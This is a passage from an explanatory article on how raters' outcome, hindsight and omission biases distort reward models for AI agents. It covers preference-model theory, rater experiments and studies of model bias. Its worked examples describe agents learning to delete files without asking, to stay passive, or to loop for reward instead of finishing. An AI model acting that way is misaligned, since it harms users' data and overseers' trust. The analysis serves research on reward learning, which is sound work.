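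In a second study by Wilson and colleagues, participants who rated the AI also saw the human version, and vice versa. This had no significant effect on their judgments. In their explanations, participants often said the AI was programmed and so hadn't meant to do what it did. They saw the humans as acting on purpose, although some excused them for making a mistake.

So the gap is probably not a slip that people correct when they notice it. Many participants think a program and a person differ in ways that justify different blame, and seeing the two side by side only reminds them of that. Asking raters to imagine a human employee in the agent's place therefore seems unlikely to make their standards much more consistent. Wilson and colleagues did not vary the endings, so their result does not show that comparing a lucky run with an unlucky one would also fail.

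### From a paragraph to a log

Vignettes are good at isolating causes because only a few words differ between versions, so a difference in ratings must come from those words or from chance. This makes it credible that the description of a machine can change how people judge it. People who design rating tasks constantly choose how to present the agent, including whether to call it an assistant or a tool and whether to show its reasoning.

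The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge that results from described machines may not generalize to encounters with real ones, but defend the method partly because many people will learn about robots from news stories. A rater is somewhere between the two, since the rater also reads about what a machine did, but reads the machine's own record and may have read two hundred others that month. Many participants in the older experiments had probably never used anything like an AI agent, and Malle and Scheutz expected people's responses to change as robots did.

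Participants in these experiments were also asked different questions. They judged wrongness, blame, intention and causation, and occasionally trust. None were asked whether a decision was a good choice given what the machine could know, which is often what a developer wants raters to judge. The effects found when members of the public judge how much blame a robot deserves might be much weaker in trained raters with a written standard.

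The biggest difference between reading a vignette and rating an agent from its log may be that a vignette has a narrator. Stuart and Kneer's participants were told plainly that Jarvis knew about the pollution, and this affected their judgments more than anything else in the story. A rater has to decide from the log whether the agent took in a warning. Even when told what the robot and the employee knew, participants who read about the illnesses were less sure that the robot knew than that the employee did. Without a narrator, a rater can rely more on the outcome to decide what the agent must have known. Research on people suggests that a bad outcome would make the agent seem to have had more warning, but Stuart and Kneer's robot seemed, if anything, to have known less.

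## What skewed ratings teach a reward model

An agent usually learns from a reward model's scores rather than directly from human ratings, so the harm from skewed ratings depends partly on how developers fit the reward model. When raters respond to luck, their ratings can teach the reward model to favor the worse policy (way of choosing actions), and collecting more ratings doesn't help.

### From votes to scores

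Reward models trained on votes nearly always rest on the same model of choice. Each run has a score, and the chance that a rater prefers run A to run B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = score of A − score of B

This is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 about 73% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Conversely, if raters prefer A in a share *p* of comparisons, the best-fitting gap is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

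The formula leaves open what the scores measure. Suppose each step of a run has a reward *r*, a number for how much good or harm it does by the user's own standards. Let V(*s*) be the total reward an agent can expect on average from situation *s* onward if it always chooses well. Let Q(*s*, *a*) be the same average if it first takes action *a* and chooses well afterwards. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, compare three ways to score a segment, which is a stretch of a run:

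- Partial return = Σ *r*, the rewards collected during the segment.
- Regret = Σ [V(*s*) − Q(*s*, *a*)], the amount by which the actions fell short of the best available ones.
- Change in expected return = Σ *r* + V(end) − V(start), the rewards collected plus any improvement in the agent's prospects.

Low regret is good, so the choice formula uses minus regret as the score.

Most research on learning from votes has assumed that people judge clips by partial return, the total reward within the clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which that seems wrong. One car is speeding toward a brick wall when the clip ends, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The speeding car has the higher partial return because it hasn't hit anything yet. Regret and change in expected return both favor the car that escaped.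 Partial return has the same problem with a clip that ends just after an agent has broken a backup, before anyone needs it.

When nothing is random, regret and change in expected return are the same measure with opposite signs. Each action then has only one possible result, a reward *r* and a next situation *s′*, so Q(*s*, *a*) = *r* + V(*s′*). The regret of a step is V(*s*) − *r* − V(*s′*). When these are added up over a segment, the values in the middle cancel, which leaves:

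Regret = V(start) − Σ *r* − V(end) = −(change in expected return)

Once luck enters, Q(*s*, *a*) is an average over several possible results, and the actual result can be better or worse than that average. This adds a term:

Change in expected return = −regret + luck, where luck = Σ [*r* + V(*s′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

Knox and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket that costs $2 and has a one-in-a-million chance of paying $1 million. The ticket loses $1 on average, so buying it has a regret of 1 whether or not it wins. But if it wins, the partial return and the change in expected return are both 999,998, so buying it looks like an excellent decision by either measure. In these terms, an outcome effect occurs when the luck term affects ratings that are meant to measure regret.

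### Learning to delete without asking

The agent that finds an old folder on a company's server can delete it at once or ask the user first. Suppose deleting it gains 10 if nobody needs the folder, which has a probability of 0.95, and loses 100 if somebody does. Deleting then gains 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average. Asking always gains 5, because it takes a little time but avoids the risk of losing 100. Asking is therefore slightly better, and V(start) is 5.

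| What happens | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asks first | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent deletes, nobody needs the folder | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Agent deletes, somebody needs it | −100 | −105 | 0.5 |

Suppose raters compare a run that deletes with a run that asks, and always pick the one with the better result. They prefer deleting in 95% of pairs. If the reward model's input ends with the agent's last action, it doesn't show whether anybody needed the folder, so every deletion gets the same score. The best-fitting score gap is ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9, in favor of deleting. An agent trained on that score would stop asking, even though raters who went by regret would have picked asking every time.

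More votes would only bring the measured share closer to 95%. The votes record how often raters prefer one run to another, but not how much better it is. If losing a needed folder counted as a loss of 1 million instead of 100, deleting would lose about 50,000 on average, and raters would still prefer it in 95% of pairs. An agent trained on these votes can therefore become reckless even if every disaster appalls the raters.

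Showing the reward model the outcome would not necessarily fix this. It could then correctly learn to rank a lucky deletion above asking, and asking above a disaster. But perfectly consistent votes establish only that order, not how far apart the scores should be. If the model happened to space the scores evenly, at 1, 0 and −1, deleting would average 0.9 and still beat asking.

In theory, a developer can estimate how much better one response is than another from how often raters slip, because they slip less often when the gap is large. Suppose slips follow the logistic formula, with all the rewards divided by 10. Raters then prefer a lucky deletion to asking in 62% of pairs, and prefer a disaster to asking about once in 36,000 pairs. To learn how bad the disaster is, a developer would have to count those rare slips. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that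 real datasets usually compare any two responses only once. They add that correcting a spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice could each win nearly every vote, so a reward model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

### What no amount of voting can recover

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Their examples include raters' incomes and criteria, but an ending that only the rater sees also fits the definition. They prove that when there is hidden context, a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins.

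The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. The folder example doesn't meet this condition, because luck affects the outcome of deleting but not of asking. Luck should therefore distort the ranking less when raters compare options that are about equally risky. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can recover the ranking by average value in every case, even with unlimited data.

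Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, reach a similar result in a setting with no hidden luck. They treat training as choosing which of a model's existing strategies to use for each request, when the model can't always identify the right one. Even with unlimited, error-free votes, the best achievable model can be many times better than the one training produces. In the worst case, that ratio grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

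Strategies that do reasonably well on all requests but are seldom the best on any one are most at risk. Zhao and colleagues think this is why votes tend to suppress backtracking, in which a model goes back and reworks its own reasoning. Asking before deleting is similar, because it is unnecessary in most runs and is rated below a shortcut that happened to work. Developers could tell raters not to penalize unnecessary caution, but they would first have to know which behavior needs protecting.

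These theorems show that votes can mislead, but not that they usually do. In the folder example, the votes would have favored asking if it had been the better choice in most individual runs as well as on average.

### When averaged scores do better

Suppose raters instead give each run a number equal to its true reward. Deleting averages 4.5 and asking averages 5, so the order is right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds generally when a developer fits the reward model by least squares, which minimizes the squared errors in its predictions. The model's scores then approach the true averages, even when its input omits the endings.

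A scale from 1 to 5 may not preserve this advantage. If raters give a lucky deletion a 5 and a disastrous one a 1, deleting averages 4.8. If they take off a point for the delay when the agent asks first, asking gets a 4, and the worse policy again scores higher. Raters can't give the disaster a score low enough to reflect how bad it was. Whitfill and Slocum note that a score of 1 out of 5 doesn't mean something is a fifth as good as a 5.

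Rare disasters also take a lot of data to measure. Ten deletions have a 60% chance of including no disaster. The true difference between the policies is only 0.5, while the results of deleting have a standard deviation of about 24. A developer would need roughly 9,200 deletions to estimate the average result with a standard error of 0.25.

Averaging also preserves any exaggeration that raters share. Suppose the loss is really 80, so deleting averages 5.5 and is the better policy. If raters react to each disaster as though it had cost 100, deleting averages only 4.5 in their scores, and the agent learns to ask when it shouldn't. A strong reaction to bad luck can therefore make an agent too timid when raters give scores, even though the same reaction can leave it too reckless when they vote.

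Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, because money is a familiar scale and $5 is worth five times as much as $1. They collected over 25,000 such amounts from five people. Giving an amount took 6–10% longer than voting. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on votes. However, the payments were hypothetical and the responses came from chatbots. Someone who has just read about a lost folder might also exaggerate what they would pay to avoid it.

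### How an agent learns to do nothing

The side-effect effect and omission bias can combine to favor inaction. Suppose the server's disk is nearly full. If the agent does nothing, the disk will fill up and the company will lose 2 hours of work. Cleaning up the disk prevents this loss, but is equally likely to save another team 3 hours or set it back 3 hours. These side effects cancel out on average, so cleaning up is worth 0 hours and doing nothing is worth −2 hours.

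If raters count harmful side effects twice as heavily as helpful ones, their scores for the clean-up average 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 6 = −1.5. If they also count harm from an omission at half its true size, doing nothing scores −1.

| Raters' habits | Cleaning up | Doing nothing | Learned reward favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skew | 0 | −2 | Cleaning up |
| Harmful side effects count double | −1.5 | −2 | Cleaning up |
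| Harmful omissions count half | 0 | −1 | Cleaning up |
| Both | −1.5 | −1 | Doing nothing |

The two habits reverse the order here only when combined. Raters who overlooked the full disk altogether would rate doing nothing at 0, which would favor inaction even more.

The weights are only illustrations. Experiments on people suggest the direction of both habits, but they don't measure how many hours saved would offset one hour lost. The results for machines are mixed, and some participants blamed a robot at least as much for failing to act as for acting.

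Voting would be no safer in this example. With or without the skews, raters would prefer the clean-up whenever it helped the other team and doing nothing whenever it didn't. The clean-up would get 50% of the votes, leaving a gap of 0, so the reward model would not learn to favor the better policy.

### What raters would have to judge

Knox and colleagues asked which ways of judging pairs of segments provide enough information to recover what the user wants. They imagined a dataset in which every possible pair appears infinitely often. A way of judging is *identifiable* if every reward function that best fits the judgments in that dataset leads to the same best policies as the true reward function.

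Regret is provably identifiable, whether or not raters make random slips. The lowest regret is 0, and only segments containing nothing but the best available actions reach it. The top-ranked segments therefore show which actions are best in each situation.

Partial return is not identifiable when raters make no errors. In the proof, a safe action always earns 0, and a risky action has an equal chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The risk is worth taking if the win is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. Raters who compare results rank the win first, the safe action second and the loss last in both cases, so no method can determine from their votes which policy is right. Change in expected return has the same weakness when results are random.

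Partial return has another problem, even when luck plays no part and raters sometimes make mistakes. If a task can end at different times, adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change votes between segments of equal length, but it can change which policy is best. An agent that loses 1 point per step will hurry to the goal, but if it gains 1 point per step instead, it will avoid reaching it.

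The result for regret assumes that raters know which decisions were best. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a rater doesn't. A person wants a robot to reach a treasure and wrongly believes that if it leaves the left side of a grid, it will reappear on the right, so the person prefers that it go left. A learning system that is given the real layout, and built on the assumption that the person knows it too, infers that there is something valuable on the left. Marklund and Van Roy suggest scoring a segment by its rewards plus the person's own estimate of what will follow. Under their assumptions, this recovers the person's goals even if the estimate is wrong.

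Hindsight bias is a mistaken belief of this kind, and it can undo the benefits of judging by regret. If the chance that somebody needs the folder is *q*, deleting is worth 10 − 110*q* on average, which is better than asking if *q* is below about 4.5%. The true risk is 5%. Suppose raters who see a harmless ending estimate it at 4%, while those who see a disaster estimate it at 15%. At 4%, deleting is worth 5.6 and looks better than asking. At 15%, deleting has a regret of 11.5. Since 95% of deletions end harmlessly, raters again prefer deleting in 95% of pairs, even though they all tried to judge the decision.

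An error this small reverses the order only because the two policies are nearly equal. But the mechanism is realistic, since participants in the strawberry farmer experiment also judged the farmer mainly by how likely they thought the flood had been.

### Treating regret as reward

Most developers who fit a reward model to raters' votes treat its output as a reward, even though the raters may have been judging decisions. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show that if raters judge by regret, the fitted function approximates the *optimal advantage*. This is the negative of each action's regret, so the best action in every situation gets 0 and all others get less than 0.

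This mistake is harmless if the approximation is exact, because an agent that treats the optimal advantage as its reward ends up with the same best policies. It may even learn them faster, because it receives a penalty for each bad action immediately instead of many steps later.

In practice, the fitted values are imprecise, and votes between segments of equal length don't determine whether the best actions get exactly 0. If some get slightly more, an agent may be able to collect reward by repeating a loop of actions, such as rechecking the same folder on a server, and never finish. If every such loop reduces the total reward, the agent has a reason to end the task as soon as it can, even when it should continue.

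Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds, using simulated votes. In 75 runs, treating the function as a reward gave different results from choosing the action with the highest value. In 73 of those, they could predict the better approach from whether the loops gained or lost reward and whether the best policy was to finish. Adding steps with no reward after the end of each task brought the best actions' values closer to 0, but not all the way.

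This problem doesn't affect the usual way of fine-tuning chatbots, which treats each reply as a complete task, because the training is then the same whether the developer calls the fitted function a reward or an advantage. Agents that take many steps are more exposed if developers add up the rewards over a whole run. The reassuring part of the analysis also covers only raters who judge decisions, and experiments are needed to test whether real people do so.

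### Why agreement and accuracy look fine

In the folder example, two raters who judge by results will agree on every pair. A reward model that always prefers deleting will correctly predict 95% of held-out votes, which the developer kept out of training to use as a test. A reward model that prefers asking has learned the better policy but will correctly predict only 5% of them. A developer who chose between the two by accuracy would choose the model that prefers deleting.

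Adding raters doesn't remove a skew they all share. Suppose each score is the run's true quality plus the shared skew and an independent random error for each rater. Averaging the scores of *n* raters divides the typical random error by √*n* but leaves the skew unchanged. If the skew is −0.4 and individual errors have a standard deviation of 1, the average score from 100 raters will usually be between 0.2 and 0.6 points too low.

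*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this argument about stressful working conditions, which might shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. The paper presents this shift as a hypothesis and does not measure it, but the arithmetic applies to any habit that raters share.

*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) used a simulation to show how patterned errors can mislead a developer. The researchers created data with known correct labels, corrupted the labels as a human coder might, and trained a small neural network on them. When the errors were random, they had little effect on what the network learned, and its true accuracy was higher than its accuracy measured on the corrupted test labels. When the simulated coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy could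 then be higher than its true accuracy.

When the real pattern in the data was weak, this happened even with Cohen's kappa above 0.8, which many researchers treated as a guarantee of quality. In the simulation, overusing a label still lowered agreement between coders, but a habit that led all raters to the same answer wouldn't lower it.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. But they warn that consistency checks can't catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". A rater who always scores the result when asked about the decision would also pass these checks.

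A larger model doesn't solve the problem either. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers rated 1,600 news summaries. Making the model judge 64 times larger raised its average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowdworkers stayed close to zero. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, but their ratings depended partly on the article and hardly at all on which system had written the summary, even though the ratings were meant to compare the systems.

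The paper suggests checking how much of the variation in ratings comes from what the ratings are meant to compare. If raters score the same run with different endings, a developer could calculate how much of the variation in decision scores the ending explains. That share should be close to zero when the record is complete.

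## Studies of people labeling an agent's runs

If raters judged runs by regret, a developer could work out from their ratings which decisions were best, regardless of how luck affected the outcomes. The most direct evidence on whether people judge this way comes from two studies by overlapping teams, in which people compared clips of a simulated delivery van. The van is a much simpler agent than a language model that edits files, and only one of the experiments involved luck.

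### A van that can't be unlucky

Knox and colleagues recruited people online to watch a van drive around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the trip. Each move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 point and a roadblock subtracts 1. The instructions presented the points as dollars, and participants drove the van themselves on practice maps to learn the point values.

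Each rater then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or who ever preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 raters.

Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate each clip's partial return and regret and test which better predicted the raters' choices. For example, three moves toward the destination have the same partial return as three moves away from it, so only their regret differs. Regret predicted the choices better, but neither formula predicted individual choices well. Cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means that the regret formula typically gave a rater's actual choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return.

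Knox and colleagues also fitted reward functions to the votes and checked how well a van trained on them would drive. With fewer than about 100 votes, the regret formula produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial return formula. With about 180 or more, both formulas always did. The comparison favored partial return, because the researchers had collected some of the pairs only to help that formula. Without those pairs, it produced driving worse than random moves.

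Nothing in this task was random, so regret and change in expected return always rank two clips the same way. The votes therefore show that people consider where the van is heading and don't just add up the points so far. They can't show whether people forgive a good decision that turns out badly, because no good decision in this task could turn out badly. Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge by decisions or by outcomes, and that training or the rating form could influence which they use.

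### Showing, teaching and asking

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested that suspicion in five experiments, mostly with the same delivery task. Each experiment had a control group and groups that the researchers tried to steer toward one way of judging. The table shows how many of the raters' choices each way of judging predicts, assuming raters always pick the clip that does better by that measure.

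| What the researchers changed | Way of judging they aimed for | Raters (steered / control) | Choices predicted, control group | Choices predicted, steered group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed a score beside each clip | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showed a score beside each clip | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained the raters | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
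| Trained the raters | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained them, then changed the task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Trained them, then changed the task | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changed only the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changed only the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Changed only the question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
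| Changed only the question, random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

In the first experiment, one group saw the points each van had earned so far. Another saw its "opportunity cost", the amount by which its moves had lowered the best score it could still reach. Nobody told the raters to use these numbers, but their choices shifted strongly toward whichever one they saw. A developer couldn't use this method in practice, because calculating opportunity cost requires the reward function that the ratings are supposed to reveal. Still, the result suggests that a number on a rater's screen can strongly influence their ratings, so displaying an automatic success score next to a run may do the same.

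The second experiment taught raters to work out one of the two quantities instead of giving them the numbers. Raters practiced on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12, and the researchers warned them against the other way of judging. Both kinds of training shifted ratings toward the quantity taught (*p* < 0.01), but the final question also named that quantity, so the effect can't be attributed to the training alone. Raters trained on regret reported agreeing with the rule more often (an average of 6.3 out of 7) than those trained on partial return (4.2), which suggests that people find regret the more natural standard.

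To teach raters about regret, the researchers told them to pick the path with the "biggest possible final score", meaning the points so far plus the most the van could still earn from where it ended up. This is actually change in expected return, which is easier to explain than regret and gives the same answers in this task. But a developer who reused the instruction for agents on a real server would teach raters to reward luck.

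The third experiment tested whether raters could apply the same training to a task it didn't cover, as they would have to in a real project. After training, they judged a spaceship flying to Earth past asteroids, with different rewards. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret made no difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning regret and then a second set of rules tired people. Raters trained on regret found it harder to stay focused, but their average difficulty rating was only 2.4 on a scale where 7 meant "very difficult", which doesn't sound like exhaustion. The control group's choices also fit regret fairly well already, which left less room for improvement. The researchers suggest that future training teach people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculation.

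The fourth experiment changed only the question, which would be by far the easiest remedy. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices toward partial return (*p* < 0.05). Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no reliable effect. The choices fit regret very slightly better than the control group's by one measure and slightly worse by another. The researchers had picked these wordings by voting among themselves, and other wordings might do better. One option they rejected asked which path an expert would be more likely to take.

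These results come from very few people. The statistical tests treated every choice as a separate observation, although each rater made about 50 of them, so the *p*-values are probably too small. The researchers also excluded many participants for failing to understand the task, including 33 of 60 in the experiment on questions. In the first training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret, so the groups may no longer have been alike.

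As in the earlier study, the researchers excluded anyone who preferred a clip ending at a sheep to one that didn't. This rule makes sense when hitting a sheep is always the driver's fault. But if the van could hit a sheep through bad luck, the rule would exclude raters for correctly preferring a good decision that ended badly. Developers who screen raters with "obvious" test questions could make this mistake without noticing.

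Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained vans on each group's votes. In most cases, vans trained on steered votes drove near-optimally more often than vans trained on the control group's votes. The main exception was the group trained on partial return in the second experiment, whose votes included too few pairs in which one trip ended early. But the driving also improved in two cases where the steering had no reliable effect on how well regret fit the raters' choices. Chance differences between small sets of votes may explain part of the improvement.

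### A van that can

The last experiment added luck. Some cells on the new map were tunnels, and a van that entered one came out of another, chosen at random. Entering a tunnel was a good bet when the van was far from its destination but a bad one when it was close.

Suppose a van three moves from its destination enters a tunnel whose possible exits are 1, 12 and 14 moves away. On average it will come out nine moves away, so entering is a mistake that adds about six moves to the expected trip. If the van happens to come out one move away, the clip is a gain of two moves when measured by change in expected return, but still a loss of six when measured by regret.

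The ten raters whom nobody had tried to steer answered the question, "Which path do you prefer?" Their answers are the closest thing to a direct test of outcome effects in people labeling an agent's runs. Change in expected return, which includes luck, predicted 67.8% of their choices, while regret, which excludes luck, predicted 65.9%.

The gap points toward an outcome effect, but it is tiny. The group made at most 500 choices, so 1.9 percentage points is fewer than ten of them, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report no test of the difference. Most of the choices may also provide no evidence about luck, since the two measures give the same answer whenever neither van enters a tunnel. If the measures gave opposite answers for 50 pairs, raters sided with the result in about 30 and with the decision in about 20, which would be a noticeable lean toward outcomes. If they did so for 250 pairs,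 the split was about 130 to 120, which would be practically no lean.

These raters also had no reason to ignore luck, since preferring the path that ended next to the destination was a valid answer to the question they were asked. A better test would use the ten raters who answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", because that question resembles the one Baron and Hershey put to their students. Regret fit those raters' choices slightly better than the control group's on the cross-entropy measure (*p* = 0.41), but it correctly predicted only 61.2% of them, a lower share than for the control group. Neither difference was significant. The researchers don't give the matching percentage for change in expected return in this group, which would show whether luck still swayed people who had been asked about the decision. Someone could calculate it from the raters' choices, which the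 researchers have published.

A third group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers meant this wording to draw attention to where the van ended up, but it produced a shift toward regret instead. This was the experiment's only significant shift (*p* < 0.05 in the main text, *p* < 0.01 in an appendix). People may have taken the question to be about which path they would choose at the outset, before they knew where a tunnel led. Such a small change in wording could be a useful way to make raters judge from the agent's point of view, but the result was unplanned and came from ten people, so it would need to be replicated first.

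Even a larger version of this experiment would leave many questions unanswered. The raters knew the exact odds, the clips lasted three moves, and coming out of the wrong tunnel hurt nobody, whereas the stories that produced large outcome effects ended in deaths.

### Raters who know they are teaching

The van experiments varied what raters saw and what the researchers asked. People's choices can also depend on how they think their answers will be used.

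In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) used the ultimatum game to study whether people behave differently when they are training an AI. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Some participants learned that their responses would train an AI to make proposals. Across five experiments, these participants changed their responses to teach the AI to make fair offers, even when they would never benefit from the training themselves. They kept up the new behavior when they played again knowing their responses would no longer train an AI. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants playing for $1 to $6, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU.

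*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three follow-up experiments on whether people deliberate when they train an AI. Participants who were training an AI rejected unfair offers on principle, even though accepting them would have earned them more money both immediately and later. The researchers conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation.

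Someone who rejects an unfair offer gives up their own share to punish the person who made it. If raters bring the same attitude to an agent's runs, they may use low scores to teach the agent a lesson. In the experiments on people, outcomes affected judgments about punishment more than any other judgment. Raters who know that their scores will train the agent might therefore react more strongly to a deleted folder that someone needed than raters who are only filling in a test report. This is a guess, because the game involved no bad luck and participants weren't rating anyone's conduct. A developer could easily test it by telling only half the raters what the scores are for.

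### Reasons for choices nobody made

Asking raters for their reasons may not reliably show whether luck affected a rating. In a study reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people recruited online compared pairs of chatbot replies, chose the better one and then explained their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected reply under a heading that said the person had selected it. Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never reported one. Earlier experiments found this effect, called choice blindness, at a similar rate when people chose between photographs of faces.

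In one case, a participant had chosen a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The reply swapped in for it wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised that reply for giving "specific and accurate information".

This doesn't mean that 91% of preference data is wrong, because the swap came after the vote and ordinary rating sites don't swap replies. The page showed only one reply and no label, so some people may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine of them described the trick afterwards though they hadn't objected to any of the swaps. Some explanations also matched the reply the person had originally chosen.

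The study is better evidence about explanations than about votes. People can write a fluent, specific reason for a choice they didn't make. A rater who marked an agent down because an accountant lost a file could write, and believe, that the agent was careless. Written reasons may still help a developer find misread logs or misunderstood instructions, but they are weak evidence that the outcome didn't affect the rating.

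Wu also reversed some of the votes used to train two reward models. Reversing 10% at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer would probably not notice. Reversing about 16% halved the average gap between that model's scores for preferred and rejected replies, while halving the gap in the larger model took about 33%. Reversing the 30% of votes on the closest pairs erased nearly all of what the models learned, but reversing the 30% on the clearest pairs left most of it intact.

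If luck affects votes on agents, it probably does so mostly when the decisions in two runs were about equally good, because an obvious blunder is hard to overlook. The errors would then fall on the votes where Wu found that errors do the most damage. Unlike random reversals, luck always pushes votes toward the run that ended better, so these percentages are at best a rough guide.

A rater's condition might also affect their ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five predictions and a plan for a pilot study to test their hypothesis about stressful work, but no data. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, with much less from people who compare AI responses. Outsiders would also struggle to test the hypothesis on raters, because datasets seldom record how long someone had been working or what they had just read. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore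 propose looking for traces of the effect in the language of finished models, which could support the hypothesis only indirectly. A company could more easily check whether its raters give harsher scores right after reading a disastrous run, since it knows the order in which they read the runs.

### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have had people rate the same run by an AI agent with different endings. The experiments on people and robots changed the endings of short stories, and the van experiment compared clips that differed in moves as well as luck. None of these labeling studies tested side effects or omissions.

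Most ordinary labeling projects ask raters about the outcome of a run. Raters should base that answer on the outcome, so the labels can't be used to measure how the outcome affects judgments of a decision. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), for example, nine graduate students watched 931 runs by agents operating phones and labeled whether each one succeeded. On average, two raters agreed 88.4% of the time.

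Some projects filter out runs affected by some kinds of bad luck before raters see them. Sun and colleagues automatically discarded runs spoiled by network failures, frozen programs or websites that block bots, so that a failing verdict would reflect the agent's own failure. This filtering doesn't correct for good luck, and it can't catch ordinary misfortunes, such as an accountant needing an old folder.

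In another study, *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), a person with a background in software engineering read 40 agent runs and marked where the agent went wrong, without being told which runs had failed. This annotator generally did not mark mistakes in successful runs, which suggests that a careful reader can tell a good deal from the record alone. But there was only one annotator, and nobody labeled the same runs knowing the outcomes, so the study did not test whether that knowledge makes people find more mistakes in failed runs.

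*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) is the closest match to the missing experiment, but it used language models instead of people. In its short written records, an agent chooses between two tools for a routine job such as sending invoices. A log shows that one tool has worked in 80–93% of past runs and the other in 50–70%. Each record has two versions, which are identical except that the job succeeds in one and fails because of a temporary error in the other. A language model wrote a lesson from the record, and a fresh copy of the same model read the lesson, the full log and the last result before choosing a tool for the next run.

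The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading a lesson from a chance failure of the better tool, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no such effect.

Human raters could read the same logs and score the agent's choice of tool. The logs would also help separate bias from reasonable inference. Half of them include a statement that failures are independent, one-off events, so a failure is no evidence that the better tool has stopped working. The other half leave this open, so a reader could reasonably suspect a new fault. The effect on the models was about 4 percentage points when the log ruled out a continuing fault and 18 when it didn't. People who marked the agent down after a failure in the first kind of log would have little excuse, because they could see that the agent had chosen the better tool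 and that the failure was due to chance.

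## Language models before and after fine-tuning, and as judges

If habits of blame and praise pass from raters into trained models, the models should show them. Developers first pretrain a language model to continue text of every kind, then fine-tune it into an assistant that answers questions. Some companies publish both versions, so researchers can ask each the same moral question. If the pretrained version shows little bias and the fine-tuned version shows a lot, something in the fine-tuning probably caused it.

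The comparison can't show which part of the tuning is responsible. Fine-tuning usually combines demonstrations (example answers for the model to imitate), written guidelines for its behavior, and ratings of its answers. Biased people could pass on a habit through either the ratings or the demonstrations. A guideline could produce a similar habit even if nobody involved was biased. Tuning may also only bring out a habit the model already had. Pretraining text presumably contains many human moral judgments, and a model may express them clearly only once it has learned to answer questions.

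### Side effects rated from 0 to 10

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) made this comparison for the side-effect effect in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used 80 short scenarios, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill caused the deaths intentionally. They collected 283 ratings of every scenario from each model, to match the number of participants in an earlier study of people.

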